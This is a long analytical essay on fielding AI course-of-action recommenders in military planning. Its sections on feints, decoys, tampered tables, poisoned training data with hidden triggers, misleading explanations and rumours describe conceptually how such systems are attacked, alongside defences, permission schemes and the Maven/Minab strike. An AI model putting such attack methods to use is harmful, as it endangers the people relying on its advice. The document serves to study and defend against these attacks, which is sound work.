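| Make a sound system look wrong | Aircraft fly towards the ship every night and turn back, so every warning seems false | Rejecting good advice |
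| Make a compromised system look sound | An intruder changes the radar warning times in a database, and the recommender writes fluent reasons for a plan that can't work | Checking bad advice and following it anyway |

Induced distrust occurs when an adversary deliberately makes users lose trust in a sound system. Doubting every warning is no defence against it. A staff that does so may avoid falling for decoy aircraft, but it also loses trust in the system, which is what the enemy sent the aircraft to achieve.

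### Why most warnings of rare attacks are false

Suppose a warning system catches 90 percent of attacks, an attack comes on one day in 1,000, and the system gives a false alarm on 1 percent of quiet days. Over 100,000 days, the system catches 90 of 100 attacks. The other 99,900 days are quiet and produce 999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 1,089 warnings, about 8 percent, are real.

The enemy then begins to stage feints, in which aircraft take off, boats leave harbour and radio traffic surges, but no attack follows. If false alarms now occur on 5 percent of quiet days, the system raises 4,995 of them, and under 2 percent of its warnings are real. The enemy has done this without touching the software, which still catches nine attacks in ten.

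In general, if h is the share of attacks that the system catches, f the share of quiet days with a false alarm, and p the chance of an attack on a given day, the chance that a warning is real is

hp / [hp + f(1 − p)]

When attacks are rare, the false alarm rate f affects the share of warnings that are real much more than the detection rate h does. Catching every attack would raise that share from 8 percent to only 9. For half of the warnings to be real, the system could give a false alarm only about once in three years. A less sensitive system would give fewer false alarms but also miss more attacks. If false alarms fell back to 1 percent of quiet days but the system caught only half of all attacks, about 5 percent of its warnings would be real.

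This weakens Nagy's argument about Pearl Harbor. Like the radar in the Patriot example, the system has a good overall record, right on 99 percent of days before the feints, even though most of its alarms are false. A commander could fully accept that record and still reasonably think today's warning is probably false.

A system's record in wargames can make matters worse. If half of the games include an attack, about 99 percent of the same system's warnings will be real. Officers who learned to trust it in those games would then see 11 false warnings for every real one in service, where attacks are rarer. They might conclude that the system had broken, even though it was working exactly as before.

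A warning that is probably false can still be worth acting on. Under the rule for required reliability, acting on a warning with an 8 percent chance of being real is worthwhile if the gain when it is real is more than 11 times the loss when it is false. The feints raise that threshold to about 55 times. Putting pilots in their cockpits may still be worthwhile at that threshold, even though launching all six fighters is not.

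Feints make the recommender's warnings weaker evidence, so officers are justified in trusting those warnings somewhat less. They go too far if they also stop trusting its fuel calculations, which the feints have not affected.

### Israel in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. Reservists made up 80 percent of the Israeli army, so the country depended on its intelligence services for at least two days' warning, but it got only a few hours. Brookings' *Enigma* describes how this happened.

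In April, Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian insider who spied for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had warned that war would come in mid-May. Military intelligence thought an attack very unlikely. The army called up some reserves anyway, and no attack came. An Egyptian exercise ended that month, but many of the guns and much of the bridging equipment stayed near the Suez Canal.

On 1 October Egypt announced another exercise as cover for the attack. It called up reservists and moved ammunition forward, and it told almost nobody the real purpose. Israel later questioned 4,000 captured soldiers and found only one who had known on 3 October that war would start on the 6th. On the 3rd, Aryeh Shalev, the head of research in military intelligence, told Prime Minister Golda Meir that the Egyptian build-up was an exercise and reminded her that his directorate had been right in May. Yet Syria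 now had 850 tanks near the front, up from 250 in the spring.

*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) disputes the familiar account that a costly mobilisation in the spring made Israel reluctant to mobilise again. Citing minutes of government and general staff meetings, it argues that Israel's leaders did not think war was imminent that spring and called up reservists for an Independence Day parade. If so, they had no false alarm to regret. What Shalev said to Meir also points to a different lesson than the story of the boy who cried wolf does, because he was appealing to his directorate's good record of predicting that nothing would happen.

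Feints were not the only cause, and Brookings mainly blames a fixed belief that the Arab states would not start a war they were bound to lose. Rezk, in *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur 'intelligence failure'*, argues that British and American intelligence understood the Egyptian president's intentions very well but misjudged what his army could do. The exercise gave people who already thought an attack was unlikely a reason to dismiss the evidence for one.

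Some of that evidence would have been hard to fake. On 5 October the Soviet Union began flying the families of its advisers and diplomats out of Egypt and Syria, which made no sense if Egypt was only holding an exercise. Military intelligence still rated war unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front that day, according to INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*. He was right to act even though he had been told war was unlikely, but he overestimated how well the regular army could hold without the reserves.

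Israel's leaders also counted on secret listening devices in Egypt to alert them to an attack, and took the devices' silence to mean that none was coming. According to the scholar Uri Bar-Joseph, one device had fallen into Egyptian hands by accident some months earlier, so officials restricted use of the others, which were off (The Wilson Quarterly, 2014). The Forward's *In the Trenches, Panic and Disillusionment* reports Bar-Joseph's further claim that Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, said he had activated them when he had not.

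With the figures above, silence from a working system lowers the estimated chance of an attack that day from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000, while silence from a system that is off leaves it unchanged. A recommender's screen should therefore distinguish between "no threat found" and "no data received".

### How distrust spreads

*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) reports a laboratory experiment in which students did a tracking task while an automated aid watched another system for faults. An aid prone to false alarms harmed their performance more than one that tended to miss faults. The false alarms made students respond less to the aid's alarms and also rely less on its silence as a sign that nothing was wrong.

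One faulty aid can lower trust in others. Keller and Rice (2010), in *System-Wide versus Component-Specific Trust Using Multiple Aids*, gave people a simulated flying task with several gauges, each monitored by its own aid. People treated a perfectly reliable aid much like the unreliable one beside it. If officers do the same, the enemy can discredit a whole recommender by attacking its weakest part. But the participants had little time to learn each aid's strengths, and staff who use the software for months may be better at telling its parts apart.

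Trust can also recover. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, asked over 200 people to rate their trust in a series of AI answers, many of them wrong and accompanied by misleading explanations. After people detected one such attack, their average trust in the next answer was 4.1 out of 7. It was about 2 after ten detections in a row and above 5.8 after ten sound answers in a row.

Those figures probably exaggerate the effect of experience, because someone who spots ten attacks in a row was likely more suspicious from the start. Whether the previous answer was sound or misleading made almost no difference on average. Trust fell only from 4.9 to 4.5 over the whole session. A single bad experience may therefore do less lasting harm than studies of algorithm aversion suggest, at least when people judge unrelated questions and have nothing at stake.

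### Decoys, tampered data and rumours

Decoys are the oldest of these attacks and the one with the most evidence that it works. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes an exercise in the Gobi Desert in which one side set out dummy guns and imitated the signals of real units. The decoys fooled the other side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting. That side revealed its own guns by firing at the decoys, and it lost more than half of its firing units. The story doesn't show that AI made the difference, since decoys fooled people long before AI existed. A recommender that plans from a false picture of the battlefield can produce an excellent plan for a situation that doesn't exist, and its explanation may still describe its reasoning accurately.

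Tampering changes the data or the software itself. An intruder might alter a maintenance table so that it lists six serviceable fighters instead of five. Someone with access to training data could teach a model a false pattern, or plant a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour only when a particular input appears. Researchers have done this in laboratories, sometimes with only a few hundred corrupted examples. Nobody has publicly documented such an attack on a course-of-action recommender in war.

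An attacker who controls the explanation can hide an error. In an experiment by Fan and colleagues, people who said they had relied on the explanation trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (average ratings of 4.53 and 4.59). The most convincing explanations resembled expert writing, with statistics or citations and a neutral tone. On easy questions, people trusted wrong answers much less than right ones (3.69 and 4.98), but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones.

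The small gap between 4.53 and 4.59 understates people's ability to notice mistakes. Someone who noticed one would probably report relying on their own knowledge, and among those who reported this, the gap was much wider, 4.47 against 5.76. The lesson for a staff is to check a plan against facts the recommender did not supply.

An adversary can spread rumours of tampering without any access to the system. Suppose a recommender gives good advice 95 percent of the time if it is sound and 20 percent of the time if someone has tampered with it. If the commander thinks there is a chance r of tampering, the overall chance of good advice is 0.95 − 0.75r. When the required reliability is 0.90, a rumour that raises r to 7 percent makes the advice not worth following. When the requirement is 0.64, as it was for plan Alert, r would have to exceed 41 percent. The enemy can therefore most easily stop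 a commander from using the software for decisions that require the highest reliability. This is a calculation, and there is no well-documented case of a rumour putting a military planning system out of use.

### An enemy who can predict the advice

Software that always picks the plan with the best average result may be easy to predict. Suppose the frigate's fighters can guard only one side, and the ship's chances of survival are as follows:

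| | Attack from the north | Attack from the east |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the north | 90% | 50% |
| Guard the east | 60% | 80% |

If 60 percent of past attacks on a ship came from the north, guarding the north saves the ship 74 percent of the time and guarding the east 68 percent, so the recommender always chooses the north. An enemy who works this out attacks from the east, and the ship's chance of survival falls to 50 percent. If the staff chooses at random, guarding the north a third of the time and the east the rest, the ship survives 70 percent of the time whichever side the enemy attacks from. That is four points worse against an enemy who hasn't adapted and 20 points better against one who has.

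Choosing at random makes advice harder to explain. If a commander asked why the fighters were going east tonight, the only explanation would be that the software picked east at random, so the commander would have to trust the method.

Armed forces already worry that adversaries will predict their plans. In *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, an article in a Taiwanese navy journal, 張 fears that AI wargaming by China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) will anticipate Taiwan's unconventional defence plans and find forces Taiwan hopes to keep hidden. The article proposes polluting the data and using decoys. It is unknown whether any force can yet predict what another's planning software will recommend. A staff can estimate how predictable its own recommender is by asking a red team with only public information to guess the system's first choice in a series of new cases.

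### Chinese, American and Russian thinking

Chinese military writers openly discuss attacking AI. Defense One reports that in May 2025 *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's official newspaper, recommended attacking an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power together. Attacks on trust fit an older Chinese idea, "cognitive warfare". SCSP's *Decoding China's AI-Powered 'Algorithmic Cognitive Warfare'* (2024) explains that cognitive warfare aims to influence the beliefs of enemy troops as well as civilians.

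PLA writers also worry about their own systems. PLA Daily (2020) warned that algorithms built on big data remain vulnerable to data poisoning, and that breaking into an enemy's systems is normal in war. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from PLA-linked publications. They found concern about fake signals, maps and videos, hidden backdoors, and "information cocoons", in which commanders stop looking beyond what the AI shows them. They also found concepts for using AI to speed up decisions, but no evidence of concrete use. Articles like these reflect the PLA's thinking and do not establish what it can do.

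American writers have proposed similar attacks. *Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a US officer's thesis, calls for investment in ways to deceive an enemy's machine learning. C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025) proposes a doctrine of AI countermeasures that would also exploit the biases of enemy leaders. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* argues for secretly corrupting training data. These are individuals' opinions, not US policy. Publicly known American programmes are defensive, including DARPA's GARD, on resisting deceptive inputs, and IARPA's TrojAI, on detecting backdoors.

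Less is public about Russian plans for countering military AI. In the 1960s, Soviet theorists developed the idea of reflexive control, which means feeding opponents information that leads them to make the choice you want, apparently freely. Software that turns reports into recommendations is an obvious target for this technique, but that is an inference from the theory, not evidence of a Russian programme.

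### Defences and what they cost

Each piece of information in a plan can carry a record of where it came from, when, and who has changed it since. An officer could then see that somebody edited the maintenance table at three in the morning. But information with no suspicious changes in its record can still be false, because a decoy can fool a genuine radar. Strict rules about these records can also exclude useful reports, such as a hurried radio message from an ally whose system records sources differently.

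Independent sensors help more with feints. If a second sensor has the same error rates as the first but unrelated errors, about 89 percent of the warnings that both give are real, compared with 8 percent for one sensor alone. When feints raise the first sensor's false alarms to 5 percent but don't affect the second, 62 percent of the shared warnings are still real. If the same feints fool both sensors every time, the share stays below 2 percent. The second source should therefore track something that the enemy can't easily imitate, like the departure of the Soviet families in 1973. A second sensor costs money, and requiring both to agree also means missing more attacks, because two independent sensors that each catch 90 percent of attacks will both catch only 81 percent.

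Testers can attack the recommender before an enemy does by feeding it decoys, altered tables and weeks of feints. They should report its false-alarm rate under feints separately from the rate on ordinary days. Defense One recommends including real and fake targets in every major US exercise. The test results show the system's weaknesses, so the staff must protect them, but operators need to know enough of them to recognise an attack.

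Nagy's chains of events can help here if they include conditions for whether a report is true as well as whether it arrived, so that the backup plan covers a false report. For example, the airfield could send two fighters at the first warning and hold four back until a second source confirms the raid. Those four will arrive late if the raid is real.

A staff that regularly practices planning without the recommender can keep working when it has to switch the software off. This practice takes time from other training, and falling back on manual planning can also produce a worse plan. If a scare makes the staff drop plan Alert for its own plan Overhead on a night when the radar aircraft can fly, the enemy has lowered the ship's chances by 20 points without attacking. Switching off only the suspect part is better, because a staff that doubts the warning feed can still use the fuel calculations.

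Before anyone suspects an attack, the commander should decide who may suspend the recommender and what evidence is needed to return it to use. Technicians can start by checking the installed software against the approved copy with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any part of a file changes. A matching hash rules out changes since approval, but not earlier tampering. Technicians can then rerun stored problems with known answers and compare the suspect data with the original reports.

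The staff's response should depend on the cause. If one data feed was at fault and the software is unchanged, the system's earlier record still counts once the feed is clean. If someone altered the software, the earlier record doesn't apply to the new version, and the staff needs new trials. If a war leaves no time for trials, the staff can limit the recommender to work that officers can check quickly. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, recommends regular recertification and a record of both system flaws and user mistakes. The staff can also use that record of flaws and mistakes to answer future rumours.

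Officers' renewed trust in the system shouldn't count as evidence that it is safe. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, people regained trust after a run of sound answers, and an attacker can let the system give such a run before attacking again.

### Whether a good record protects the system

A track record protects well against claims that the system performs badly. If the enemy spreads a story that the recommender is wrong half the time, 97 documented successes in 100 trials refute it. The record protects much less against a story that the system has a hidden trigger and will fail only when the enemy sends a signal. A sound system and one with such a trigger would both have succeeded 97 times, so the successes give no reason to favor either explanation.

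An attack also does more harm when the user trusts the AI. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, simulated a person who relied on an AI after it had performed well and stopped after it had performed badly. Over ten decisions, a couple of attacks did more harm than many, because frequent errors drove the simulated person back to their own judgement. This result follows from rules the researchers chose, and no people took part. Of 9,275 papers on deceptive inputs to AI, the same team found only nine that dealt seriously with the people who use it.

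Even a long record of success on quiet days shows little about how the recommender copes with an enemy who is trying to fool it. Success against red teams that used decoys, feints and false reports is much better evidence, and these exercises also teach officers what an attack looks like. The most important recommendations should still get independent checks, since an enemy would wait for those before exploiting a hidden flaw.

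Israel's experience with Marwan shows how hard it can be to settle such doubts. He had given Mossad scores of genuine documents, and on the eve of the war he warned that it would begin at 6 p.m. the next day, but it began at 2 p.m. Zeira came to believe that Marwan was a double agent who had supplied good intelligence so that he could mislead Israel when it mattered. Mossad's reviews repeatedly concluded that he was genuine, and Brookings reports that most experts agree. Many Egyptians still regard him as a national hero who deceived Israel.

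## Deciding whether to field, restrict or withdraw the system

Israel had to act on Marwan's warnings before anyone could settle which side he was on. An armed force with a new recommender will also have doubts that testing can't remove in time. But it can grant permission to use the software one kind of task at a time, and set conditions that end each permission.

### Four permissions

Nagy's nine stages go straight from wargames and equipment tests to advising commanders in the field. A force can divide that last stage into smaller ones:

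| Permission | Evidence needed | Who signs | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running: the software records advice that nobody in command sees | It passes security tests and works with the staff's real data | Head of planning | Gaps in the log, or advice that leaks into the staff's plans |
| Advice on low-risk tasks | 29 good plans in 29 new cases | Chief of staff | Four bad plans in the latest 30 |
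| Advice on lethal operations, with independent checks | Required reliability shown for this kind of decision, against red teams free to deceive it; staff who catch planted errors | Operational commander, after outside testers report | Untested conditions, changed software, or one serious failure of a new kind |
| Faster use, with shorter checks | Trials in which shorter checks let through no more bad plans than full ones | The commander's superior | Spot checks that find missed errors, or signs of deception |

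A navy might choose other numbers and signatories. Whoever signs should be accountable for losses caused by bad advice. The last permission needs a more senior signature because a commander short of time has the most to gain from dropping checks.

A task is low-risk if the staff can notice and reverse a mistake before it does much harm. Rostering an airfield's ground crews meets this test. An error in scheduling a tug could leave a frigate stranded for days, so that task isn't low-risk, even though it may look like routine logistics.

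A limit of four bad plans in 30 is a compromise between false alarms and missed declines. A recommender that is right 95 percent of the time has a 6 percent chance of reaching the limit by chance in any given 30 plans. If its reliability falls to 80 percent, that chance rises to 88 percent, but at 90 percent it is only 35 percent, so the staff would probably miss the smaller decline. Even at 80 percent, the software needs an average of 20 plans to produce four bad ones. That delay is tolerable for rosters, but for lethal operations the permission should also end after any event likely to cause failures, such as a software update.

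US Army Cyber Command already grants AI agents permissions in a similar way, but for work on computer networks rather than military plans. Ceder (2026) reports in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* that staff watch the agents perform routine tasks, and a board decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised. In October 2026 humans were still supervising all the agents' work. The command's head, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said an agent could do in two days what took a support officer six months. He didn't say what evidence the board requires or how often it has refused permission.

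### The frigate's permissions

Suppose the frigate's staff are allowed to use the recommender to defend ships against air raids, with independent checks, in conditions like those of the 200 wargames. None of those games included a storm, so the permission is suspended during tonight's storm. The staff can still use the software's fuel calculations, but the commander falls back on plan Overhead.

If the storm clears after 12 hours, the permission applies again. An officer then calls the squadron to confirm that the radar aircraft is flying, another counts the serviceable fighters, and the red cell looks for a way to beat the plan. If all three checks go well, the commander can switch to Alert. The permission doesn't cover the missile boats to the east, so the staff needs its own plan for those.

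An absolute ban on using the software outside its approved limits would sometimes lead to deaths, because even doubtful advice can be worth following when the staff has no plan of its own. The commander should be able to waive the limits for a single decision, but should record why. A superior should review each waiver afterwards. If waivers become common, either the limits are too narrow or the staff is evading them.

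### Why a record expires

A track record describes one version of the software, fed with certain data, in certain places, against a certain enemy. When one of these changes, the staff has to find out how much of the record still applies:

| Change | What to retest | What monitoring may catch |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | Stored problems on both versions, then new wargames | Different advice from the same inputs |
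| The staff adds a data source | Cases in which the source is late, wrong or missing | Gaps and impossible values |
| The force moves to a new theatre | Games with local weather, distances, allies and civilian traffic | Forecasts that stop matching events |
| The enemy adopts a new weapon or tactic | Games against a red team that uses it | Little before the first such attack |

Stored problems make retesting after an update less work. If the old and new versions recommend essentially the same plan in 270 of 300 cases, officers need to compare only the 30 pairs that differ. This can show whether the new version is worse on familiar problems, but not whether it is worse on unfamiliar ones. If the supplier has seen the stored problems, the results will make the update look better than it is.

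Monitoring works best for errors that happen often. A staff can soon tell if the software starts to overestimate how many fighters will be ready at dawn. But a month of good forecasts can't rule out rare disasters or hidden triggers.

Each permission should also expire after a set period, perhaps 90 days. Otherwise, it will continue if everyone is too busy to review it, which is most likely during a war.

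### American and British rules

The Pentagon has rules for testing AI, but none sets how well a course-of-action recommender must perform. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, mainly for programmes that the Pentagon's test office oversees. Under the manual, testers examine how a system performs in realistic conditions with the people who will use it, and continue to evaluate it as it changes. A 2025 guidebook gives advice on testing during development. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the test office to 46 staff, about half its previous size.

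Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't fully do what people intend. The memorandum describes testing and certification as processes that can obstruct fielding, and it creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. It also calls for the department to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. One of its priority projects develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, including campaign planning.

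The memorandum still allows testing, but its 30-day deadline leaves only about 21 working days to do it. One team playing and judging one wargame a day couldn't complete the 29 flawless games needed to show 90 percent reliability. Two teams could, but showing 99 percent would take 15 teams. A force can meet the deadline more safely by first allowing each new model only silent running and low-risk tasks, and keeping the older version for lethal operations until the tests are done.

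Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, mostly doesn't apply to recommenders, because software that proposes a plan for people to carry out isn't a weapon. Its application is less clear if engineers build the software into a weapon, because the directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes functions such as ranking targets for an operator. The 2023 version requires designs that let people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It also requires new testing when machine learning changes how a weapon operates, and a staff could sensibly adopt that rule for its planning software.

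The law of war applies whatever software a staff uses. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan or decide on an attack to verify targets, choose means and methods that reduce harm to civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't military. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but accepts an obligation to take feasible precautions. What is feasible depends on the time and information available. In the frigate's case, fishing boats may be sailing among the same islands as the missile boats, so a pilot has to identify a boat before firing even if the recommender has an excellent record. A commander who shortens checks without a military need to hurry will find it hard to argue that longer ones weren't feasible.

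Britain's rules cover recommenders more directly. *JSP 936* (2024), the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, applies to AI across defence, so it covers planning aids that a weapons-only policy would miss. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the organisation and requires teams to assess risks throughout a system's life, with more senior approval for riskier projects. However, each team still decides what counts as enough evidence, and a busy team could fill in the forms without doing demanding tests.

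### Georgetown's recommendations

The most practical public advice for commanders comes from Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a report from CSET. They make five recommendations, all about people and organisations rather than technology:

1. Commanders should set the time, place and context in which a unit may use the system, and be able to reverse that decision when conditions change.
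2. Operators should train on the system and its limits, and those involved in lethal decisions could take exams for a formal qualification.
3. Units should regularly show that they can carry out the commander's intent with the system, and share performance data with analysts and testers.
4. Each unit should have a Responsible AI officer, similar to a safety officer, who advises operators and reports incidents.
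5. The armed forces should keep a central, searchable collection of reports on system flaws and user mistakes, and consider publishing some of them.

Probasco and colleagues use the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a gun that defends ships against missiles, as their model for strict permission. It can fire on its own, but crews enable that setting only under strict conditions and by a known procedure. Probasco and colleagues worry that easy-to-use software will instead spread to every task. For example, a tool that summarises reports for an intelligence officer may be unsafe for a senior commander who lacks the background to spot what it has missed.

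The five recommendations would help a unit notice when its permission to use the system is no longer appropriate. But they include neither a required success rate nor a number of failures that should end a deployment, so a commander who wanted to keep a popular system could follow all five and never find a reason to withdraw it. The conditions for withdrawal should therefore include specific numbers, written down before the system becomes popular.

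### Maven in the Iran war

The largest public case of AI in wartime planning is the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US forces used the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, to combine intelligence and help choose targets. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days.

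Most of this was targeting support, not course-of-action advice. Targeting involves deciding whether a site is a lawful military target and how soon to strike it, but a course of action can be bad even if every target in it is genuine. Maven did some of both. Klare reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven picked the unit best placed to strike a target and generated courses of action with attack directions and munitions. These were plans for hitting a chosen target, closer to the weapon matching in DASH-2 than to a plan for protecting a frigate for 30 hours.

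Nobody has published how often Maven's suggestions were good. The 13,000 strikes don't show this, because a system that recommended worthless targets could have led to just as many. By July the US commander in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly said that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet O'Connor describes Iran as still attacking US forces in November. That doesn't make the recommendations bad, since Maven was never meant to decide whether striking more targets would win the war.

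Anthropic's Claude was part of the system when the war began, but accounts of its role differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes it as suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Klare writes that by May the Pentagon had barred Anthropic from military work because the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and that it had recruited OpenAI and others to take over. A supplier can therefore change for political reasons in the middle of a war, and what users had learned about Claude's mistakes would apply only partly to its replacement.

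### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Klare gives a total of more than 170. The building had once belonged to a military base.

The best-documented cause is out-of-date intelligence. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, according to Los Angeles Times reporting relayed by The Decoder. Officials later reviewed the building several times without updating the database. Under US doctrine, checking the intelligence behind a target (target vetting) is optional, and it isn't clear whether anyone vetted this one.

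The role of AI is much less certain. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officers and other sources also blamed human intelligence work and thought the site had probably come from a list that people had compiled over decades. But Klare cites a preliminary military assessment that the school was on an AI-generated list with too little human supervision. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found that wrong intelligence, old images and excessive reliance on Maven contributed to the strike. The French site Developpez.com relayed this under the headline *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, which calls Palantir's AI the origin of the strike, a stronger claim than the one Bloomberg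 reported.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026). Both companies have an interest in giving these answers. Amodei's answer also reveals a practical problem, because a supplier can't correct its model's mistakes if it can't find out how the model was used.

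The Pentagon could settle much of this but had not released its findings by 26 November. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had struck the school. Egypt Independent reports that, according to members of Congress, the investigating officer submitted a first report in April and US Central Command has held it since.

A hearing in Washington on 16 September added arguments but no widely known findings about Minab. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research centres and a governance institute. None represented the Pentagon, Palantir or Anthropic. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses warned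 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

Minab is evidence mainly about the conditions for using a recommender, and only weakly about whether the recommender gives good plans. The same software might have performed perfectly with a correct target list, so more wargames with clean data wouldn't have revealed the danger. Permission for lethal operations has to cover the age of the data and the time reviewers have, as well as the quality of the program. Pace matters because it multiplies errors. If one target in 1,000 is wrong, a force that strikes 13,000 will hit 13 wrong ones.

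Minab also does not show that the military should use less AI. Albergotti points out that software could have compared old and new satellite images, or found the school with an internet search. Software that flags possible schools for human review is much easier to justify than software that proposes targets, because a false alarm takes an officer only a few minutes to check. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

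### Speed and evidence

People who want faster fielding argue that delay also harms people. Officers must choose a course of action even if the software isn't ready, and the hurried staffs in DASH-3 produced viable plans less than half the time. US officials credit Maven's speed with preventing Iran from rebuilding what it had lost. Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, calls it a dangerous failure to leave Pentagon staff work as it was decades ago, though he warns that too much automation would weaken critical thinking and accountability.

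Delay can do a lot of harm. Suppose a navy faces one decision like the frigate's each month, and the recommender would raise the ship's chance of survival from 74 to 80 percent. Waiting a year for more tests would lose an average of 0.7 ships. But if the software would lower the chance to 68 percent, fielding it a year early would lose just as many. Someone who is 80 percent sure that the software helps would expect early fielding to save about 0.4 ships, and someone who is 50 percent sure would expect it to save none. The case for fielding early therefore depends on how strong the existing evidence is that the software helps.

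Advocates also say that people learn to trust a system by using it. The experience of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, offers some support. When the Iran war began, the command placed data specialists beside its operators and had the specialists deliver a first version of each tool within 24 hours. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that they built about 33 apps in two weeks. One summarised the previous day's movements in about 15 seconds, a job that had taken four or five people hours. Operators could compare such a summary with flight records and report errors the same day. The command gave no error rates, but logistics is a reasonable place to learn by doing, because most mistakes would delay cargo rather than kill someone.

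Strikes give much poorer feedback. Commanders may not learn for months whom they killed, and they never see what would have happened if they had waited. Faster operations also leave reviewers less time. Noah Sylvia of RUSI said in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that commanders were under greater pressure to create targets quickly. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, one of the witnesses in September, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review a target is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. Civilians harmed by an early mistake have no say in whether the experiment is worth it.

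Maven's history tests the claim that use builds a record. *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that the US military introduced the image-recognition software to Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor says they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected this account. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but a count of correct detections couldn't show whether attacking it was right.

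Shabibi's analysis found no evidence that introducing Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm, and its headline says that harm increased. The analysis can't show that Maven caused the increase, because other aspects of the campaign may have changed and the military keeps secret which strikes Maven aided. The same secrecy prevents supporters from showing that Maven helped.

Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks an answer afterwards, whether it came from a human or a machine. Fast fielding is easiest to defend where someone checks the system's answers within days and has the authority to stop it. For lethal operations, the first evidence should come from wargames, silent running and low-risk work, and combat should add to it. Maven has been used in combat for nearly nine years, but there are still no public figures on whether it makes strikes more accurate.
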